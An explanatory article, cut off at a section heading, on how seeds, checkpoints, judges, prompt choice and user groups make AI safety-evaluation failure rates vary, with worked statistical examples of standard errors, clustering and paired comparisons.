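# Variation across training seeds, checkpoints and user groups in AI evaluation reports

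## Where the numbers in an AI evaluation come from and why they vary

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI system behaves. To test a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, evaluators usually give it a list of prompts (questions or requests), grade the answers, and publish the share that passed or failed. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and academic researchers and government institutes run their own. In a safety evaluation, many of the prompts are requests the model should refuse, and the main result is a failure rate, which is the share of answers that count as unsafe under the evaluation's own rule.

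An AI evaluation usually reports a single number for a single version of the model, averaged over everyone who might use it. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) remark in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that papers rarely give more than one number per benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The number depends on many choices, some random and some arbitrary, and most of them could have gone another way without anyone calling the result wrong. To know whether a rise from 5% to 7% means anything, a reader has to know which of those choices could have produced it.

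### From recipe to reported number

In a hypothetical but typical case, a developer reports that its new model has a failure rate of 5%, based on 20 unsafe answers out of 400.

The model began as a training recipe, meaning the data, code and settings without the random choices. The data alone involves many decisions. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, count the source dataset and all its filtering, deduplication and mixing as one "data recipe". The developer then executed the full training recipe once, from start to finish, which is one training run. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start at random values. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes a huge body of text in shuffled order, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the model slightly better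 at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one).

The random choices in training depend on a seed, the starting number from which a computer generates "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. The same seed gives the same sequence. Pretraining seeds control different things in different projects. In the models that Chang and colleagues study, the seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, whereas Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that differ only in their starting weights, so "seed variance" means slightly different things in the two papers. Graphics processors can introduce small numerical differences even when the seed is the same, and Chang and colleagues got different models when they repeated a run with its original seed. With another seed, the developer would have had another model from the same recipe, but its failure rate is unknown because nobody trained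 it.

During a training run, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Madaan and colleagues kept 21 per run, one for every 10 billion tokens. The last checkpoint is the natural choice to build on, but budget and schedule partly determine when a run ends, and a slightly shorter run would have produced slightly different weights.

A pretrained checkpoint (a base model) continues text but doesn't reliably answer or decline questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, and often on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Safety examples in this material teach the model to refuse some requests. The post-training seed is another source of random variation. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, it sets only the order of the examples.

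Post-training also produces checkpoints, which requires a second choice, and evaluators may have tested a version that was never released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final "snapshots", Anthropic's term for checkpoints, unless the text specifies otherwise. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards, so even a report on "the final model" needs to specify which configuration the evaluators tested.

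The evaluators put their 400 prompts to the model, but they could have written another 400 or worded the same requests differently. Whether that matters depends on what they want to know. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of questions like them. The same distinction applies to failure rates. Readers of a safety report nearly always want the failure rate on the wider universe of prompts, since no real user will type in the 400 test prompts.

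The model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The sampling seed determines the draws, and the sampling temperature sets how strongly they favour the most likely tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token.

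Temperature can change the failure rate. Suppose that for some prompt the model's first token begins a refusal with probability 70% and a harmful answer with probability 30%. At temperature 1, about three answers in ten are failures. At temperature 0, the model refuses every time, so the report shows no failures, though people who use the model at temperature 1 can still get the harmful answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because doing so can shift the score. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that the output of larger models can still vary at that setting, and it gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the recommended range for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

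The next step is to label the 400 answers as safe or unsafe. In the automated evaluations that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers, an automated judge does this. The judge is software, often another language model. Chang and colleagues use WildGuard, a judge model that labels each answer as a refusal or not. Under their rule, a coherent answer that isn't a refusal counts against the model, even if it contains nothing a criminal could use. A judge that flagged only usable harmful content would give a lower rate of unsafe answers on the same set.

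*The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) separates four ways in which such verdicts can go astray or simply differ:

- the same judge changes its verdict when it grades the same answer again;
- it has a steady bias, such as a preference for whichever of two answers comes first;
- its verdicts shift with its own temperature and the wording of its instructions;
- another judge model disagrees with it on a fair number of items.

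If a second judge, as defensible as the one in the example, had flagged 28 of the 400 answers, the reported rate would have been 7% for the same model and text.

The last step, averaging, can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the prompts were in Spanish and produced 11 failures, while the other 300 were in English and produced 9. The failure rates are 11% for Spanish and 3% for English, so the 5% in the report doesn't match the rate for either group. A gap between languages is realistic, since Anthropic's system card explicitly states that output quality varies by language.

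### Mean, variance, standard error and confidence interval

Each unsafe answer scores 1 and each safe answer scores 0. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of answers. For the 20 failures in 400 answers, the mean is 20/400 = 0.05, which is the failure rate.

The variance measures how far the individual scores lie from the mean. It is the average of the squared distances:

$$\frac{20 \times (1-0.05)^2 + 380 \times (0-0.05)^2}{400} = 0.0475$$

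For scores of 0 and 1, the variance equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.218 here and describes the spread of single answers.

Nobody cares much about the spread of single answers, though. What matters is how far the 5% itself is likely to lie from the value it estimates, and that typical distance is the standard error. For independent answers it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number $n$. Miller gives the formula for 0-or-1 scores as

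$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 5% ± 2.1 points, or about 2.9% to 7.1%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh prompts and answers, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true rate. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve, and it is unreliable on small tests. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) advises against using it for them. The calculation is also unreliable when failures are very rare. If a model has no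 failures in 400 answers, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the random draws in each answer. The ordinary standard error, with one answer per prompt, covers both parts without separating them. Suppose Model A has a 5% chance of failing on every prompt, while Model B always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. Each can produce 20 failures in 400 answers, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points for both. If evaluators ran the same 400 prompts again, Model A might fail 14 times or 27, while Model B would fail on the same 20 prompts. All of A's variation comes from sampling the answers, and all of B's comes from the choice of prompts.

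The interval covers only the variation from sampling answers. All 400 answers came from one set of weights and were graded by one judge, so the data can't show how the result would change with another judge or training run. Collecting more answers from the same model and judge doesn't help. With 40,000 independent answers and the same 5% rate, the interval shrinks to about 4.8% to 5.2%. The stricter judge's 7% is then far outside it, although that judge is no less reasonable than before. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows algebraically that the part of the error caused by a judge's treatment of particular systems shrinks as the number of judges grows and doesn't depend on the number of test items.

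### The levels of variation

The result could have differed at each step that led to the 5%, and there is a separate question to ask about each step.

| Level | What could have been different | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which requests the evaluators chose, and their wording | Would other prompts of the same kind give the same failure rate? |
| Sampled answers | The random draws behind each answer | Would this model fail as often if it got the same prompts again? |
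| Judge | The judge model, its instructions and its own random draws | Would another reasonable judge label the same answers unsafe? |
| Checkpoint | The point in the run at which the developer saved the weights | Does the rate hold for a version from slightly earlier or later? |
| Post-training seed | The order of post-training examples and other random choices at that stage | Would the same base model fail as often after a second post-training? |
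| Pretraining seed | The starting weights, the data order, or both | Would a second run of the whole recipe give a model that fails as often? |
| User group | Whose requests the evaluators count | Does the average hold for these people in particular? |

Measuring the variation takes far more compute for some rows than for others. A second sampled answer takes almost none, and a second judge takes one more pass over existing text. A second pretraining run takes as much compute as the first, which is a large part of why so few people have one to compare with.

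User group differs from the other sources of variation in the table because a user's language or age isn't random. Repeating the test doesn't average out a gap between Spanish and English prompts. The table includes user group because a single overall figure hides this variation along with the other kinds.

### Which levels published error bars cover

Most published error bars cover at most the variation from prompts and sampled answers, and many cover only one of the two. Messing (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which compare chat answers, publish intervals that cover the choice of items. MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which set longer technical tasks, keep the tasks fixed and count only the variation between reruns. SWE-bench,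 a programming test, and Tau-bench publish scores with no interval. For its system cards, OpenAI resamples the model's attempts at each problem and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". For Model B, an error bar from reruns alone would have a width of zero. Messing recommends reading such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and most of those named here test capability, not safety. Anand's audit agrees with it and is broader, covering 628 papers, but it records what authors disclose, not what their error bars include. Between 46% and 67% of the papers report any uncertainty, and fewer than one in four report whether the evaluation was run more than once.

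Evaluations usually rely on a single judge, but Messing notes that version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, used a panel. Evaluations also often leave out some user groups. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy, but the tests were only in English, so the error bar can't account for other languages.

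The evidence on variation from training comes from researchers who repeated training runs of fairly small models. Madaan and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters (individual weights), and Chang and colleagues used models with at most 1 billion. Chang and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed affects which jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) succeed far more than changing the post-training seed does. An interval calculated from one released model's answers does not include any of this variation, however many answers the evaluators collect.

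## Deciding what the claim covers, and so what counts as noise

Suppose a developer trains three models with the same recipe, and they fail on 2%, 3% and 9% of the same prompts. An evaluator who wants to know how the recipe does on average will treat the differences between runs as noise. For a developer deciding whether a single run is enough, those differences are the main finding. A customer who uses only the first model may not care about the other two.

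The spread is the same in each case, but what the reported number describes is different. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a trained model, which they call the artifact, from the procedure that produced it. Most published findings about BERT, a widely used language model of the time, came from a small number of released checkpoints, so it was hard to tell which were due to BERT's design and which were quirks of one copy. To separate the two, they trained 25 new copies with different starting weights and data order.

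### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians call a factor in a test a fixed effect if the claim covers only the values tested, and a random effect if the claim covers a larger set from which those values were sampled. Only random effects add to the error bar. For example, an evaluator who treats prompts as fixed estimates what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, while one who treats them as random estimates what it calls generalized accuracy.

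The data don't determine whether a factor is fixed or random. The same 400 answers can support a narrow claim with a small error bar or a broad claim with a larger one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the model as a fixed effect and the questions as random effects, which suits a leaderboard. The ranking should hold for those models on new questions of the same kind, but it doesn't cover retrained versions of them. When Sellam and colleagues compare BERT with a single outside model, they treat the outside model as fixed and BERT's seeds and the test examples as random.

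A claim can also require treating a factor as random when the test includes only one value of it, as is usually the case with training seeds. The error bar should include the variance between training runs, but the evaluator can't estimate that variance from one run, and so has to narrow the claim or state that the error bar omits it.

### Four targets

Most claims in evaluation reports have one of four targets.

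| Target of the claim | Fixed | Random, so part of the error bar |
|---|---|---|
| This released model | Weights and safeguards | Prompts, sampled answers, and the judge unless the claim names one |
| This recipe | Data, code and settings | The same, plus the seeds of every training stage |
| The next model trained this way | Data, code and settings | The same as for the recipe, plus the distance of a single run from the average run |
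| This model for these users | Weights, safeguards and user group | Prompts from that group, sampled answers, and the judge's errors on that group's conversations |

For the released model, the seeds and the checkpoint are fixed because the developer has already made those choices.

A claim about a training recipe needs a summary over all the models the recipe could produce. Sellam and colleagues use the mean of $L(s)$ over all possible seeds, where $L(s)$ is the true score of the model trained from seed $s$. They estimate it with the mean over the seeds used in training. Variation across checkpoints also belongs in the error bar if the recipe doesn't specify when to stop training.

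The error bar for the next model trained this way has to be wider than the one for the recipe's average, because a single run may land far from that average. Extra runs can't shrink it to zero. Which seeds count as noise depends on what the developer will repeat. If the next model starts from the same base model and repeats only the post-training, the pretraining seed is fixed. If it uses new data, it comes from a different recipe, and the spread among the old runs doesn't cover the change.

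The user group is usually fixed, so a gap between groups is a result to report and doesn't belong in the error bar, unless the tested groups stand in for others. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), which covers tests in several languages, separates variation within a language from variation between languages. In a claim about Spanish speakers, language is fixed. But if a developer tests eight languages and makes a claim about forty, language is a random effect, and the differences among the eight show how wrong the average could be for the rest.

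### Three runs, one release

In the example, suppose each model answered the same 400 prompts once, so that 2%, 3% and 9% are 8, 12 and 36 failures. The developer releases the first model because it was ready first. (If the developer had picked it for its low score, the 2% would be flattering for that reason alone.)

If the claim covers only the released model, the estimated failure rate is 2%. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 3.4%. This range is rough because eight failures are few for the standard error formula. The other two runs don't widen the interval. The developer may say that this model fails on about 2% of prompts like these, as scored by this judge.

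The three runs average 4.7%, so "our recipe gives a 2% failure rate" is wrong even as a point estimate. The standard deviation between runs is 3.8 points, and dividing it by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the average. With only three values, the standard deviation is very uncertain, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 4.3. The 95% interval then runs from below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate, to about 14%. The formula also assumes that failure rates across runs follow a bell curve, which they don't if the recipe occasionally produces a bad run. The developer can say little more than that three runs averaged 4.7% and one of them reached 9%.

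If a successor is retrained with the same recipe, it is a fourth draw from the same source as the first three runs. Each of the four is equally likely to be the worst, so the successor has a one-in-four chance of being worse than all three earlier runs. Its failure rate could therefore realistically exceed 9%, the highest of the three, and the released model's 2% is a poor forecast. The successor may also fail on different prompts, which is why Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming (a deliberate search for failures).

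A larger test would help with the first claim much more than with the other two, because the three runs would still be several points apart.

A developer sometimes has a good reason to drop a run like the 9% one as a fluke. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and looked for runs whose accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. It found two, and only those two had shown sudden spikes in the loss, the error that training is supposed to reduce. A developer who always discards runs with such spikes can leave them out, provided the rule was adopted before the failure rates were seen, because the rule is then part of the recipe. If the third run's training looked normal, the 9% is one of the results that the recipe produces.

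### The argument that only one model ships

A common objection is that users interact with only one model, the one the developer tested, so it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced.

The objection is correct for a narrow claim. If the claim is that this model, with these safeguards, failed on 2% of these prompts, the results of another training run of the same recipe can't make it false. Adding between-run variance to the error bar would be a mistake, because it would include uncertainty about models the claim doesn't cover.

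When a paper proposes a training method, its claim covers the method rather than a single trained model, so variation between training seeds counts as noise. *DACE* (2026) compares its safety training method with another, MAGIC, using three seeds for each. On one set of jailbreaks, the average attack success rates of the two methods differ by 12.83 points, while the standard deviations between seeds are 1.55 points for MAGIC and 0.70 for DACE. The paper describes its main safety margins as one to two orders of magnitude larger than the seed spread. Measured against MAGIC's spread, the four margins it lists are only about 3 to 10 times as large, but this is still enough to separate the methods. For compliance with harmless requests and for instruction following, the differences were within the seed spread, and the paper treats any ordering of the two methods there as noise, though a single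 run of each would still have produced an ordering. The seeds cover only one of the three models in the study, so the evidence for the other two is weaker.

*SHARD* (2026), another paper on safety training, shows what to do when retraining every model with several seeds costs too much. The researchers kept the trained weights fixed and drew five answers to each of 50 prompts from two of their seven models. The results barely changed, which tells us that sampling the answers adds little noise, but the paper acknowledges that this check doesn't replace retraining. It supports a claim about two trained models, and a reader still can't tell how much of the method's advantage is due to lucky training runs.

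The objection also fails for successor models, for the reason shown in the example. A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe and keeps the old safety result is making a claim about a model that nobody has tested.

The third run failed on 36 prompts, and the released model may have refused most of them in the one answer that the evaluators sampled. One refusal is weak evidence, because the same prompt can get a different answer next time. Those 36 prompts are therefore worth retrying on the released model, with many answers per prompt and some changes of wording.

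Such a list gives leads, some of which will turn out to be wrong. In the models of van der Wal and colleagues, runs with similar accuracy agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Those models had at most 410 million parameters and were answering ordinary test questions, so the figure for refusals in a large assistant could be quite different. Evaluators should also report the retest results separately from the 2%, because they chose the retested prompts for being difficult.

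### Two older results on lucky seeds

Much of the disagreement about seeds goes back to two pieces of research, mostly on image classifiers and on language models that are small by today's standards.

The earlier paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. In one of its examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.1 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$ and when $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$, so the early data fit both equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second with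 about 15%. The forecast therefore depends on something arbitrary, such as the fitting software's starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the same happens in neural networks by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also produced 100 language models by fine-tuning (training further on a specific task) each of five pretraining runs of BERT with 20 seeds. All 100 were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of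 models, so changing the seed affected this correlation about as much as changing the type of model. They concluded that the result of a stress test (a test built to probe a particular weakness) applies to one checkpoint, and that claims about an architecture or a learning algorithm require testing several seeds.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) seems to find the opposite. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds passed 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on one half had almost no advantage on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

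Jordan's explanation is that the runs' errors are nearly independent. Each run gets a slightly different set of difficult images right, and on a finite test some runs get more right by chance. For one pair of images, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did.

This leads to a formula for how much the runs truly differ:

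$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_{\text{test}} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items, $V_{\text{test}}$ is the variance between runs of the error rate on the whole test, and $V_i$ is the variance between runs of the 0-or-1 result on item $i$. The sum is the variance that independent errors would produce. Any remaining variance must come from runs that are better or worse on many items at once. For the CIFAR-10 models, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, but the estimated true standard deviation was only 0.033.

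### Why both results can be true

The two sets of results agree wherever they overlap. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread on ordinary ImageNet images was not significantly larger than random errors would produce (p = 0.203, meaning that chance would give a spread at least this large about one time in five). The spread was significantly larger on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions (p = 0.002). Across Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet models, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard test, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches.

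A plausible explanation is that training pushes every run towards the same performance on data like the training data, but leaves performance on other data partly to chance. Jordan leaves the question of why the extra variance appears on other data to future work. Unstable training is a second exception. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times, 2.08 points of the 2.24-point spread were real, compared with only 0.21 of 0.80 points for the smaller version.

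Differences between seeds can also affect some users more than others. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to recognize skin conditions, changing only the seed, and compared their accuracy across skin types. For most types, sampling noise could explain the variation between models. For type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin colour, the variation looked more systematic (p = 0.03), though the researchers call this analysis exploratory. A gap between user groups in one model may therefore be partly due to chance in its training run. The gap still matters to the people who use that model, but it is weak evidence that the same training recipe would produce it again.

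An evaluator testing the safety of a modern assistant has to check how large the real differences between runs are, because neither paper shows what to expect. Jailbreaks are unusual requests, which suggests large differences, but safety training now includes many jailbreaks, which suggests smaller ones.

### The split-half test

Jordan's experiment works just as well as a routine check for anyone with two or more runs of a recipe:

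1. Give every model the same prompts, with the same judge and sampling settings.
2. Divide the prompts at random into halves A and B. Keep variants of one request in the same half, or a run's weakness on that single request will show up in both.
3. Rank the runs by failure rate on half A.
4. See whether the ranking, and the size of the gaps, hold on half B.
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

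If the gaps between runs vanish on half B of the prompts, they were noise from the limited number of prompts, but if they persist, the runs do differ on prompts of this kind. Random sampling of the answers doesn't make gaps persist, because each prompt's answer is sampled separately and a run's luck on one half doesn't carry over to the other.

In the example, one split might come out like this:

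| Run | Half A (200 prompts) | Half B (200 prompts) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (released) | 3 failures, 1.5% | 5 failures, 2.5% | 2% |
| Second | 8 failures, 4.0% | 4 failures, 2.0% | 3% |
| Third | 19 failures, 9.5% | 17 failures, 8.5% | 9% |

The second run looks worse than the first, the released model, on half A and slightly better on half B, so we can't call the released model safer than the second run. The third run is worst on both halves by a wide margin. With only three runs, the size of the gap is more informative than the order, because three identical models would rank in the same order on both halves one time in six (ignoring ties).

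Jordan's formula gives the same answer without splitting anything. The variance between the three failure rates is 14.3 squared points. The sum in the formula accounts for at most 1.2 of that, which would happen if all 56 failures fell on different prompts. That leaves a true standard deviation between runs of at least 3.6 points, compared with the observed 3.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how variable the recipe is, but the limited number of prompts can't explain the 9%.

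A random split only shows whether a ranking holds for more prompts of the same kind. To find out whether a run is safer in general, the evaluator can split by kind of prompt, for example by ranking the runs on role-play jailbreaks and checking the order on requests in other languages. The order may well change. Among Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet models, accuracy on sketches explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, and 14% on a third set, which also contains many sketch-like images.

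## Measuring the noise on one fixed model

A gap between two training runs, checkpoints or user groups is hard to interpret until the evaluator knows how much one model's result varies when the model hasn't changed. So the first step is to retest the same checkpoint with the same settings and judge. If its failure rate varies between 4% and 6% on retests, a 6% failure rate at a neighbouring checkpoint is not evidence that the two differ.

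Evaluators can retest the model with the same prompts, which shows only the variation from sampling the answers, or with new prompts of the same kind, which also shows the variation from the choice of prompts.

### Repeated answers and the variance of an average

Suppose the evaluators use $n$ prompts and sample $K$ answers to each, and that prompt $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of getting an unsafe answer. The variance of the measured failure rate is

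$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the $p_i$ across prompts, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of one answer to a given prompt. Miller derives this from the law of total variance, which splits any variance into a part between groups and a part within them. Only the within-prompt part shrinks as $K$ grows, because more answers to the same prompts improve the estimates for those prompts but give no information about prompts the evaluators didn't write.

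Models A and B from earlier are the two extremes. Model A has a 5% chance of failing on each prompt, while Model B always fails on 5% of prompts (10 out of 200) and never on the rest. Model C is in between, failing half the time on 20 prompts and never on the other 180.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $V_{\text{between}}$ | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0225 |
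| $V_{\text{within}}$ | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| Standard error, 1 answer per prompt | 1.54 points | 1.54 points | 1.54 points |
| Standard error, 10 answers per prompt | 0.49 points | 1.54 points | 1.12 points |

One answer per prompt is not enough to distinguish the three models. Ten answers per prompt reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points for Model A, leave it at about 1.5 for Model B, and bring it close to 1.06 for Model C. No number of repeats can reduce Model C's standard error below 1.06.

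The share $q$ of unsafe answers to each prompt gives estimates of both variances. The within-prompt variance is $q(1-q) \times K/(K-1)$, so a prompt with 2 unsafe answers out of 5 contributes $0.24 \times 5/4 = 0.30$. The average over all prompts estimates $V_{\text{within}}$, and subtracting $V_{\text{within}}/K$ from the variance of the shares gives an estimate of $V_{\text{between}}$. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 shares divided by the square root of 200. It already includes both sources of variation, so calculating it doesn't require estimating them separately.

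Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.49 points for all three models, which is correct for A but less than a third of the true value for B.

With a budget of 2,000 answers, 2,000 different prompts with one answer each would give 0.49 points for any of the three. For a claim about the wider population of prompts, new prompts are never worse than repeats. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce, or when the evaluators want results for individual prompts. Miller advises choosing $K$ so that $V_{\text{within}}/K$ is much smaller than $V_{\text{between}}$, because more answers per prompt would then barely reduce the noise.

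Lowering the sampling temperature can reduce $V_{\text{within}}$ by turning it into $V_{\text{between}}$, which repeats can't reduce. In Miller's example, a single token determines each answer, and the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0, so $V_{\text{between}}$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

### The test's own questions and the wider set

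The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), which shows that the two need different error bars. When a claim is only about the test's own questions, those questions are fixed, so $V_{\text{between}}$ drops out of the formula above. Model B's standard error is then zero instead of 1.54 points.

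NIST illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$) gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set.

The NIST report also tries out a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the models and the questions together. A simple version for failure rates would be

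$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_i$$

where $a_j$ is the tendency of model $j$ to fail and $b_i$ is how strongly prompt $i$ provokes failures. The $a_j$ are fixed effects, and the $b_i$ are random effects drawn from a bell curve around zero. If a model fails 1% of the time on a typical prompt, then on a prompt with $b_i = 2$ its odds of failing are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times higher, and it fails about 7% of the time. With several training runs of a recipe, the equation can take a further term for the run.

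Keller and colleagues applied their version to 22 models on three benchmarks. When the mixed model fits the data well, its estimates of generalized accuracy are much the same as those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It also shows where the variance comes from. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The models answered each question more consistently in the set about small tables of data than in the set about whether an argument is logically valid, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeated answers would therefore reduce the noise more on the logic problems, which are closer to Model A.

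The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and for refusals I'd expect the bell curve to be the weak one.

If most prompts never fail and a few fail half the time, as with Model C, the prompts form two clumps. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check such assumptions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) allows for clumps directly by modeling a single system's success rates as a mixture of several distributions. Its estimates from 5 trials per task stayed close to those from 80. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits a mixed model with a random effect for each prompt to repeated runs of two safety tests, SafetyBench and BBQ (which tests for social bias).

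### Prompts that come in groups

Safety evaluators often take one harmful request and wrap it in several jailbreaks, or translate it into several languages. The resulting prompts aren't independent, because a model that refuses the request in one form will probably refuse it in others. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}, \qquad D_g = \sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar s)$$

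Here $s_i$ is the score of prompt $i$, $\bar s$ is the overall failure rate, and $D_g$ is the sum of $s_i - \bar s$ over the prompts in group $g$. At a 5% failure rate, a group of 10 prompts that all fail has $D_g = 9.5$, and a group of 10 with no failures has $D_g = -0.5$. Because the formula squares each group's total, the standard error is larger when failures are concentrated in a few groups.

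Suppose a test has 400 prompts, made up of 10 versions each of 40 requests, and the model fails on all 10 versions of two requests and on nothing else. The ordinary standard error is 1.1 points, but clustering by request raises it to 3.4, the same as for 40 independent prompts. The increase can be nearly as large on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

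### Two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, evaluators can subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of the differences. If both models tend to score low on the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

Suppose an old version of a model fails on 20 of 400 prompts and a new version fails on 28 of the same prompts, a rise from 5% to 7%. If the evaluators ignore the pairing, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points. But suppose both versions fail on 16 of the prompts, only the old one fails on 4, and only the new one fails on 12. The paired standard error is then 1.0 point, and the 95% interval just excludes zero.

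That result doesn't settle which version is worse, though. The 16 shared failures count equally against both versions, so the comparison depends on the 16 prompts that only one version failed, which split 12 to 4. An exact sign test treats each of these prompts as a coin toss and gives a p-value of 0.08, so a split this uneven isn't very unusual for two equally safe versions. Miller's sample-size formula suggests using about 780 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, if the two versions' failures overlap as they do here.

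Pairing reduces noise most when combined with repeated answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers models that get about half the questions right on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Wang calculates that with separate samples and one answer per question, two such models must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 8 points with either pairing or averaging over many answers, and to 2 to 4 points with both. Across many tests and pairs of models, Wang found that sampling the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Those tests measure capability, so evaluators should check whether the same is true of their refusal prompts.

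### Few prompts and low failure rates

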